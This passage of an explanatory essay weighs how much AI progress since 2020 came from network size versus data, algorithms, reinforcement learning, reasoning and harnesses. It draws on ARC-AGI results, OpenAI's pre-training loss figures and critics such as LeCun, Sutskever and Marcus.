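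Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The removable part of the loss fell as 1/*m*^(0.91 ± 0.04), and the average squared overlap between the models' representations of tokens fell roughly as 1/*m*. The Chinchilla results imply an exponent of 0.88. This agreement supports the theory, but the researchers did not change the amount of superposition in any language model, so they have not shown that superposition causes the trend. Their small networks also have no transformer layers. Liu and colleagues expect the loss from processing in those layers to matter more in models above 70 billion parameters, which have grown more in depth than in width.

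If they are right, extra width also separates more cleanly the features that a smaller network already represents. This seems to conflict with Huang's account, in which a small network learns nothing about a rare task, but Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature, while Huang and colleagues tracked whole tasks. Both found that networks learn rare features least well. In Liu's small networks with strong superposition, the less frequent features had weaker representations and overlapped more.

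Liu and colleagues also found that, among networks of the same width, those with more superposition had a lower loss. They conclude that training methods that encourage superposition could let smaller models match larger ones.

### When better data can replace size

Huang and colleagues suggest that showing a network more examples of a task may be a more efficient way to teach it than adding nodes. In the two-task example, raising the rare task from 5% to 12% of the data let the network learn it with two fewer nodes. But at width 3, this change left room for only two features of the common task instead of three, and the error on that task rose from 0.10 to 0.21.

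*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) describes the same competition between kinds of text, such as computer code and prose. In its theory, the kinds share basic skills, but their specialized skills compete for the network's capacity. Changing the mixture of text changes how much capacity each kind receives. The theory predicted good mixtures for networks larger than those used to fit it.

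Training methods can also protect rare knowledge. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) had models generate text that resembled their earlier training data, then used that text in further training. This nearly eliminated forgetting, except in models with little capacity left, which had to overwrite old knowledge to learn anything new.

The best training data also depend on the size of the network. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) compared examples that a model rated as probable with examples that it rated as improbable. Models with 1.5 billion to 4 billion parameters learned best from the probable examples. Models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters did better on most tasks with the improbable ones, but only after longer training. Training a small model on a large model's data may therefore not teach it the same things.

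Premise 3 is right that a larger network holds more, but what it adds can differ in kind. The extra capacity goes to rarer and more complex parts of the data, which can include a general method. In the modular-addition task, for example, the larger models solved pairs they had never seen, while some smaller ones did not. Huang and colleagues suggest that memory is a step towards such methods, since a network that retains examples for longer can combine them into a rule.

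Better data can replace size when developers know which task they want and have examples of it. They cannot deliberately raise the frequency of a task they have not thought of, but a larger network is more likely to have learned it from the few examples that happen to be in the text. If the text contains no examples, the task has a frequency of zero and its features have zero utility, so in this theory adding nodes would not help. Huang's simple model cannot show whether a network could solve such a task by reusing what it had learned from others, because the researchers designed its tasks to share no features.

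## How much of the progress since 2020 came from size?

Developers usually change other things when they add nodes. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and the models of late 2026, they also trained on more and cleaner text, improved their training algorithms, added reinforcement learning, let models work longer on each answer, and gave them software for taking notes and running code. The improvement since 2020 is therefore evidence of what more nodes would do only to the extent that added nodes caused it.

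### Parameter counts

| Model | Released | Parameters | Parameters used for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 2019 | 1.5 billion | All |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 175 billion | All |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 540 billion | All |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | About 1.8 trillion (estimate from leaks) | Unknown |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 2024 | 405 billion | All |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
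| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | About 3 trillion (Elon Musk's figure, unchecked) | Unknown |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion |

GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, which came out little more than a year earlier. Mistral Large 4, released six years after GPT-3, has six times as many parameters as GPT-3. The companies with the strongest models have stopped publishing parameter counts, so the largest networks of 2026 may be several times bigger than any in the table.

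The last column reflects a shift to mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain separate groups of nodes, called experts, and a small calculation sends each token to only a few of them. Mistral Large 4 uses less than 5% of its parameters on any one token, so it does under a third of the arithmetic per token that GPT-3 did, although it is six times as large. Extra experts give a network more room for what it learns without adding computation at each step, so a larger model no longer necessarily does more arithmetic per token, as it generally did in 2020.

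### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, who used to lead the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that a model's size no longer reliably predicts its performance. Small new models keep outperforming old ones that are many times larger.

Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, from 2024, scored 66.6% on the multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, while GPT-3 scored 43.9% with 22 times as many parameters. But Llama trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as much text as GPT-3, and its training took more than twice as much computation. Hoffmann's scaling formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for GPT-3, 1.95 for Llama and 1.94 for Chinchilla, which scored 67.6% on the same exams. The three networks trained on different text, so the comparison is rough, but extra text seems to explain most of Llama's advantage over GPT-3. The example is evidence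 that progress didn't require more nodes, though it may have required more computation.

Better algorithms also help. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI examined how well language models from the previous decade predicted two standard collections of text. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a margin of error of five to fourteen months. But they credited growth in computation with 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms with the rest. Their data end before reasoning models, which work through a long chain of thought before answering.

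Efficiency may improve much faster for developers copying an ability that someone else has already achieved. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the LessWrong forum, estimates the yearly gain at a factor of 60. One commenter considered this too high, because developers tune later models to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training text. The commenter also thought a factor of 3 was too low, because estimates from pre-training leave out reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers.

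Distillation complicates Hooker's argument, since some small models perform well only because someone first trained a big one. An experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek shows this, and also shows that reinforcement learning can improve a model without changing its size.

### Reinforcement learning at a fixed size

In January 2025 DeepSeek described how it trained DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The researchers gave the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3 problems with checkable answers and rewarded correct solutions, but supplied no worked examples. This raised the model's score on AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, from 15.6% to 71.0% with the same number of nodes. The score rose to 86.7%, with no further change to the weights, when the researchers had the model answer each question several times and took the most common answer.

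The researchers then applied the same method to a 32-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, which reached 47%. When they instead trained that smaller model on answers written by the larger DeepSeek-R1, it reached 72.6%, so it could learn the skill from a larger model's answers but was much worse at developing it on its own.

The two networks do about the same arithmetic per token, because DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. Its larger total number of parameters may have made reinforcement learning more effective, but the networks also came from different companies and were trained on different text.

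### GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models

OpenAI made the clearest bet on size in February 2025 with GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model. It did not publish a parameter count, but Karpathy estimated that pre-training took about ten times as much computation as GPT-4's. GPT-4.5 answered without a long chain of thought. OpenAI compared it with GPT-4o, its general model at the time, and o3-mini, a reasoning model that was far cheaper to run and therefore probably much smaller.

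| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Short factual questions | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, so the larger training run helped. Its largest lead over o3-mini was on short factual questions. This fits the sceptic's third premise and Huang's theory, in which extra capacity goes to rarer parts of the data. On the other three tests, o3-mini, a cheaper model that uses reasoning, did better. OpenAI charged 68 times as much for input text to GPT-4.5 as to o3-mini, and withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service within months.

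OpenAI released its next main model, GPT-5, in August 2025. Epoch AI concluded that it probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier generation had taken far more than the one before. The estimate relies on outside evidence because OpenAI has not published the figures. Epoch explained that reinforcement learning was then giving better returns than pre-training, but applying it to a network as large as GPT-4.5 would have been too slow and expensive. Epoch expected training computation to rise again with GPT-6.

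If Epoch is right that GPT-5 did not come from a larger training run, its performance cannot show that larger runs fail. Sceptics still often cite it as evidence against scaling. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in R&D World, called GPT-5 "just okay" and cited it, along with Meta's disappointing Llama 4, as a sign that scaling was running out.

### Larger training runs in 2026

The best evidence for pre-training since then comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the loss of 13 of its models before any reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss on held-out computer code from OpenAI's own projects as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. If these losses use natural logarithms, the perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5 and then below 2.23. Code is more predictable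 than prose, so these losses aren't comparable with Chinchilla's.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a closed company that pre-training still produces gains.

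In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 had barely lower loss than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The exception was GPT-4.5, whose loss was about as low as that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. On this reading, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reinforcement learning and reasoning, and pre-training began contributing again with GPT-5.3.

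The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits it had little held-out text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, which can shift the average loss per token.

Even if the curve is accurate, it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Cotra and Denain's lines plot loss against the date, not against parameters or computation. A steeper line could come from bigger networks, more text or better algorithms. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computation, and partly to automated research, but it did not say how many nodes it had added.

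Pachocki thinks lower loss makes the other methods work. He writes that GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model that could make good use of a chain of thought, and that this led the company to develop reasoning models. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's models began solving long-standing mathematics problems after the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Greg Brockman made a similar point to an interviewer about a 2026 pre-training run code-named Spud. He said a model that starts out more capable makes fewer mistakes when it learns by trial and error.

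If the gain from reinforcement learning depends on the size of the network, nobody can divide the progress since 2020 into fixed shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model solves 10% of a set of problems, and 20% after reinforcement learning, while a large model solves 20%, and 70% after reinforcement learning. A developer who enlarges the network first gains 10 points from size and 50 from reinforcement learning. A developer who starts with reinforcement learning gains 10 points from that and 50 from size. Averaging the two orders gives 30 points to each factor. Epoch used this method to get its figure of 60% to 95%, but the average is a convention for splitting a joint effect.

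### ARC-AGI, a test that larger models hardly improved on

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to reward learning over stored knowledge. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of small coloured "before" and "after" grids. The solver has to work out the rule that connects the grids in each pair, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize tests AI models on puzzles it has not published.

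| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | – |
| o3 (preview) | December 2024 | 75.7% | – |
| o3 (preview), 172 times the computation | December 2024 | 87.5% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 10.3% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 65.7% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% |
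| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Chollet has estimated that the computation developers used to train base models grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and GPT-4.5. Over that period, their score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from zero to about 10%. Two months before GPT-4.5 came out, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% by writing out long chains of thought and trying each puzzle several times. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, which makes the jump somewhat less impressive, but such training had not produced a comparable jump in any model that answered immediately.

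The two o3 rows come from the same weights. The second run used more computation and scored 12 points higher, at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro did slightly better for about $12 per puzzle. It cost less largely because it made fewer attempts in parallel.

The scores in the last three rows come from ARC Prize's *Results* and show how quickly the puzzles became easy for models. Size may still have contributed, because all the high-scoring general models are large, GPT-4.5 doubled GPT-4o's score, and nobody has published a comparison in which only size varied. But adding nodes would have been a poor use of money for a developer trying to pass ARC-AGI-1 in 2024.

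### Tiny networks and hand-written programs

ARC Prize also runs a contest with a tight limit on computation, and its entries show that very small networks can solve some of the puzzles. The winning paper in 2025, listed as "Less is More", described a network with 7 million parameters that applies the same few layers repeatedly to improve a draft answer. It solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2, ten times GPT-4.5's score on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop", after the practice of proposing an answer, checking it against the examples and revising it.

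That year's highest score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24.03%. The winning team, NVARC, relied heavily on synthetic puzzles and built on an earlier entry that adjusted its weights to each puzzle's examples during the test (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

The 2026 ARC Prize results came out on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. The winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, confirms both figures and adds that her system used open-source AI without internet access. Faisal also mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

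*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, which uses no neural network. It searches for a short program that reproduces a puzzle's examples, and hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at about $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC's network, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, more than either scored alone. Case and Danger present AlexNot as proof that hand-written rules can still contribute, but they don't want the field to return to them.

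These results refute the idea that only a huge network can solve unfamiliar puzzles. But the small systems solve little besides grid puzzles, and their designers supplied either knowledge of what such puzzles look like or hundreds of thousands of practice examples. By Chollet's own argument, a system can gain skill this way without becoming more intelligent. GPT-6.2 solves the same puzzles and can also draft a contract, and the small systems give no reason to think that networks their size could handle such a wide range of tasks.

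### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

The third version of ARC-AGI, released in March 2026, replaced grid puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many moves it needs compared with people. Every leading model scored below 1% at launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, although models were by then close to the maximum score on the older versions. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%.

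In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company. It lets a model carry forward the notes it writes, but not the reasoning that led to them. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the reasoning from one request to the next in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores by how much the model was set to reason before a move.

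| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The best scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, differ by 37 points, and none of that gap can come from size, because the weights are identical. It doesn't come from more computation either, since the adapter runs cost less at every setting, roughly $17,000 to $23,000 compared with $26,000 to $50,000. On the games solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster. In the Standard harness, the model probably spent much of its effort repeating reasoning it had done a few moves earlier. With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly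 mattered. TNW notes that Astra with no extra reasoning in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the leaderboard got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra, an eightfold increase in two months. Much of the press coverage instead compared the 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. Astra is a new model, so size may explain some of the rise, but OpenAI has not published what it changed.

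It is debatable which harness is fairer. People remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so the Standard harness handicaps a model in a way no human player faces. But nobody outside OpenAI can inspect what the adapter preserves. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under Standard conditions, and now publishes both scores. The choice of harness changes the ranking. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, the first model to do so. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%, respectively.

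Tools can do a lot for small models too. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize, for a round that closed at the end of June, with a small open-source language model that treats each game as a coding problem, writing and running Python between moves. By December the same team had won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. That score isn't directly comparable with GPT-6.2's 70.3% because the contest uses different games and software.

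### Why ARC Prize does not call it general intelligence

Astra did well by Chollet's definition, which is about learning efficiently. ARC Prize had tested roughly 500 members of the public and taken the median number of moves among those who finished each level. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than this median on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize, which had expected machines to need far more exploration than people, concluded that Astra had surpassed human players by this measure.

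It also found that Astra worked by turning each game into rules. The model's notes recorded objects, positions and plans in a shorthand it made up as it went. In a further test where it could run code, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting patrols in a maze game with guards. Feigenbaum's engineers used to write this kind of explicit knowledge by hand, but nobody gave Astra the rules.

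ARC Prize still declined to call the model AGI. It had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, while real problems are often open-ended. ARC Prize defines AGI to cover any skill a person can learn, and a set of small games tests only a little of that. Counting moves also measures only how much experience a player needs inside the game, not the text and practice that went into the weights beforehand, which Chollet's definition takes into account.

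Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It will test whether a system can come up with new ideas, because the existing versions mostly require it to find and apply rules that someone else built into the puzzle.

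## What do critics of scaling say is missing?

ARC Prize's doubts about Astra concern how little its games test, while other critics name particular abilities that they expect networks to lack at any size. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. The disagreement is about whether larger training runs will keep producing gains, and also whether those gains could ever amount to general intelligence. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, finds little hard evidence that the gains will stop soon. Most of the critics' arguments are therefore about whether the gains will be enough for general intelligence.

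### How many researchers have doubts

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a study of the field that included a survey of 475 people. Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in companies, 53% were in North America, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

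That wording covers much more than adding nodes. Respondents may have differed on whether "current AI approaches" included reinforcement learning and tools. They could also skip topics, so a percentage in the study may represent far fewer than 475 answers. Just over 55% (about 260 people) answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% (about 150) answered those on robots and other systems with bodies. The survey also predates GPT-5.

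*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This is little evidence about whether scaling is enough, because a researcher might want to slow down because scaling works. In the same month, Stanford's long-running AI100 study concluded that scaling was hitting limits (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). OpenAI's pre-training figures, also from November 2026, are evidence against that conclusion.

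### Predicting text and predicting the world

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, told the news agency AFP early that year that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", or large language models (Fortune, 2025). He thinks text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, and he wants machines to learn it by watching. Lenat had noticed the same gap in encyclopedias and tried to fill it by hand.

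He has supported this with an estimate of how much a small child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million or so fibres of the optic nerves each carry ten bytes a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

more than 50 times as much as the largest language models of the time had received in text. But most of what the eyes send repeats what they sent a moment earlier. People born blind acquire common sense too, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of what a child learns from.

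*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) explains that a network that learns from video by predicting every pixel of the next frame wastes capacity on texture, lighting and other details that may not matter for deciding what to do. In a film of a ball rolling across a lawn, the ball's next position is easy to predict, but the movement of each blade of grass is not.

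LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a representation, the list of numbers into which a network turns its input, and never draws the picture:

1. An encoder *f* turns what the system has seen, *x*, into a representation, *z*ₓ = *f*(*x*).
2. The encoder does the same with what comes next, *y*, which gives *z*ᵧ = *f*(*y*).
3. A predictor *g* guesses the second representation from the first. The guess is *ẑ*ᵧ = *g*(*z*ₓ, *c*), where *c* is extra information, such as the movement a robot is about to make.
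4. Training reduces the distance between the guess and the real thing, L = *d*(*ẑ*ᵧ, *z*ᵧ).

Suppose the encoder has learned to describe each frame by the ball's position and speed. It encodes the first frame as (3, 2), the predictor predicts (5, 2) for the next frame, and that frame is actually encoded as (5.1, 1.9). With squared differences, the loss is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and the grass has no effect on it.

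This method can fail in a way researchers call collapse. If the encoder turns every frame into (0, 0), the predictor is always right and the loss is zero, but the system has learned nothing. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, prevents this with a second loss term that makes the representations spread out in a bell-shaped distribution, which a constant output cannot do. The network has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It plans movements up to 48 times faster than systems built on large pre-trained networks and performs competitively with them on a range of control tasks.

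*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes a JEPA's knowledge as constraints on which representations fit together, rather than as explicit rules. A robot can plan with this knowledge by trying out sequences of actions in the predictor and choosing the one that should end closest to its goal. Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved previously unseen objects on command. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) notes that it needed only a modest amount of robot data, but had to search through possible actions while it was running. Its total training data was still large, because it had already been trained on more than a million hours of video.

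*From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a study in which prediction rather than reconstruction made a video model's representations useful for choosing actions. It adds that a version of JEPA designed for uncertain futures has worked only in theory and in toy experiments.

LeCun has underestimated what networks can learn from text. In a January 2022 podcast, he said that no text explains that objects on a table move when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. But the transformer that predicted orbits without acquiring a usable law of gravity supports his view, since it shows that a network can give good answers without a model it can reuse elsewhere.

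LeCun's proposal gives little support to the argument about hand-written rules. A JEPA is also a neural network that learns its weights by backpropagation, and he objects to what developers train networks to predict.

### Learning from less experience

LeCun's 2022 position paper, whose abstract Benzon posted on the LessWrong forum, opens with the question of how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals do. Critics often use driving as an example. The Transformer article's writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles. The contrast is similar for reading. The table assumes that a learner drives at 30 miles an hour and that a person hears or reads 30,000 words a day.

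| Skill | Person | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,500 miles | 200 million miles (Waymo) | about 130,000 |
| Language, by age 20 | 220 million words | 11 trillion words (Llama 3) | about 50,000 |

Both ratios exaggerate the gap. Waymo's total includes ordinary trips its cars made after they could already drive, though it leaves out billions of simulated miles. Llama 3 also learned far more law, medicine and foreign vocabulary than any 20-year-old knows. A learner driver has had 16 years of practice at seeing, besides any inherited abilities. If LeCun's estimate of what a child sees is right, people also learn from an enormous amount of data, which weakens the claim that they need little data.

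Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet and co-founder of OpenAI and the start-up Safe Superintelligence, responded to the point about evolution in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He accepts that evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing and moving. But people did not evolve to program, and they still learn it from far fewer examples than a model needs. He infers that people have a better general method of learning, and not just useful built-in knowledge.

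Sutskever also uses this idea to explain why models of the time did brilliantly on tests but could introduce a second bug when asked to fix a first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who does well after 100. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever says models resemble the first, partly because developers design reinforcement learning exercises with the published tests in mind.

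Sutskever's analogy is plausible, but he gave little evidence for it beyond such examples. Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, which is evidence against a large gap in learning speed. Sutskever could reply that Astra had already had the kind of practice those games reward, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it had.

### An age of research

Sutskever calls the years from roughly 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. In the age of scaling, companies could invest with little risk because they knew that training a larger network with more computation and text would produce a better model. But he says text is finite, and he doesn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He therefore thinks developers must look for new methods again, "just with big computers".

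Sutskever argues from history that important ideas did not need the largest machines. AlexNet trained on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after others had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed.

Events since the interview have not settled the matter. OpenAI's pre-training loss fell faster after February 2026, which seems to count against the idea that the age of scaling had ended, but better algorithms may have caused much of the fall. Sutskever says it is ambiguous whether finding a more productive way to use the same computation counts as scaling, which makes his division into ages hard to refute. His company has raised $3 billion to pursue its own approach, but he declined to describe the learning principle he has in mind, so outsiders have nothing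 to test yet.

Sam Altman has also said that he expects a new design to bring as big a gain as transformers brought over earlier networks. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as an admission of defeat. Altman conceded less than that, because someone can expect a better design without thinking that the current one must fail.

François Chollet made a related complaint, that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". The remark dates from 2024, as Voss (2026) notes in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, but Afifi-Sabet (2026) drew new attention to it in October 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Chollet argued that OpenAI had led companies to stop publishing their best research and that excitement over language models had drawn attention away from other ideas.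 Sutskever likewise says there are now more companies than ideas. Nobody can check what researchers would have found otherwise. Chollet's complaint looks weaker now in one respect, because systems built on language models have since solved nearly all of the puzzles he designed to expose their weakness.

### Weights that stop changing

A person gets better at a new job for years, but a language model's weights stay fixed after its release, so its work doesn't change them. Sutskever considers continual learning so important that he would rather build something like a very bright 15-year-old, who knows little but can learn any job, than an AGI in the usual sense of a system that can already do everything. He argues that a person is not an AGI in that sense, because a person "lacks a huge amount of knowledge" and relies on learning continually.

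According to The Decoder, the weaknesses that AAAI's panel identified include continual learning, long-term planning, causal reasoning and memory for particular events. Sutton also wants systems that keep learning while in use.

Developers reply that a model can keep notes. Once Astra could preserve its reasoning between moves, it learned the rules of a new game with no change to its weights. But the model has to reread its notes, and they contain only what it managed to put into words. The same restriction made experts' knowledge hard to extract for MYCIN.

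Developers can update the weights instead, but new training can erase old knowledge. Marek's and Huang's experiments suggest that networks with more spare capacity forget less. Adding nodes cannot make a model learn while its weights are frozen, but it could make updating them safer.

### Rules for every *x*

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that networks need explicit symbols, including variables like the *x* in algebra. In one of his examples, someone who sees that 0010 goes with 0010, 0110 with 0110 and 1010 with 1010 will expect 1111 to go with 1111. A simple network with one input node and one output node for each digit, trained on the same pairs, tends to answer 1110.

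Backpropagation explains this, because the slope it finds for each weight is proportional to the input on that connection. Every training number ended in 0, so the slopes for all the weights leading out of the last input node were zero and those weights never changed. The last output node learned to give 0 every time. The rule "for any *x*, answer *x*" would cover all four digits at once, but the network learned each digit separately.

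Whether the network fails depends on its design. If it uses the same weights for every digit, as a transformer does for every position in a text, what it learns about the first three digits can carry over to the fourth. Marcus could answer that the designer has then built part of the rule into the network. The network that learned clock arithmetic is also mixed evidence, because it found a general method for pairs it had never seen, but its training had included every individual number.

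Marcus proposes neurosymbolic AI, which combines networks with explicit rules and reasoning. Many researchers share his view to some degree. Among those who answered AAAI's reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques, and the other 38.2% put the figure at 25% or below. It is unclear, though, what a percentage of techniques would measure.

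Developers have moved towards combining neural networks with symbolic programs. Models write and run code, and Lean checks their proofs. *Position* (2026) accepts that scaling works but argues that its returns are diminishing and that the way forward is agentic systems, which let models act instead of only answering. Marcus can count the use of programs in his favour, because running code is symbol manipulation. A supporter of scaling can answer that the networks learned to write code without anyone giving them the rules, whereas Lenat's team had to give Cyc its rules. The two sides disagree about whether engineers must build symbol manipulation into the network or can let a trained network use symbolic programs as tools.

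Marcus's evidence that scaling has failed is weaker than his argument for symbols. In an essay of March 2022, a year before GPT-4 appeared, he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall". In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* (2026), he cited a disappointing model from Meta and Elon Musk's admission that his company xAI was "not built right first time around". Neither was a controlled test, and a company can fail for many reasons besides the size of its networks. Other companies' models improved greatly in the following months. He makes a stronger argument in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, where he says that scaling laws are empirical observations, like Moore's law for computer chips, and not properties of the universe.

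### Does intelligence come in amounts?

A more radical objection is that "more intelligence" has no clear meaning. Notes from the Circus applies a test from the psychologist Joel Michell, who wrote in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if its amounts can be ordered and added together. Length meets both conditions, because a two-metre plank is as long as two one-metre planks. IQ scores fail this test because they give a person's position relative to a reference group, with 100 as the average, so someone who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70.

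The Mohs scale ranks minerals correctly by hardness, but its steps are unequal. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. If intelligence is like this, it makes no sense to draw a straight line through GPT-2 as a preschooler and GPT-4 as a bright high-school student and extend it to AGI, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner did.

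The classic reply comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who reported in 1904 that children who scored high on one mental test usually scored high on the others too. He inferred that a common factor lay behind all of them. The correlation is real, but it does not prove that amounts of this factor can be added together.

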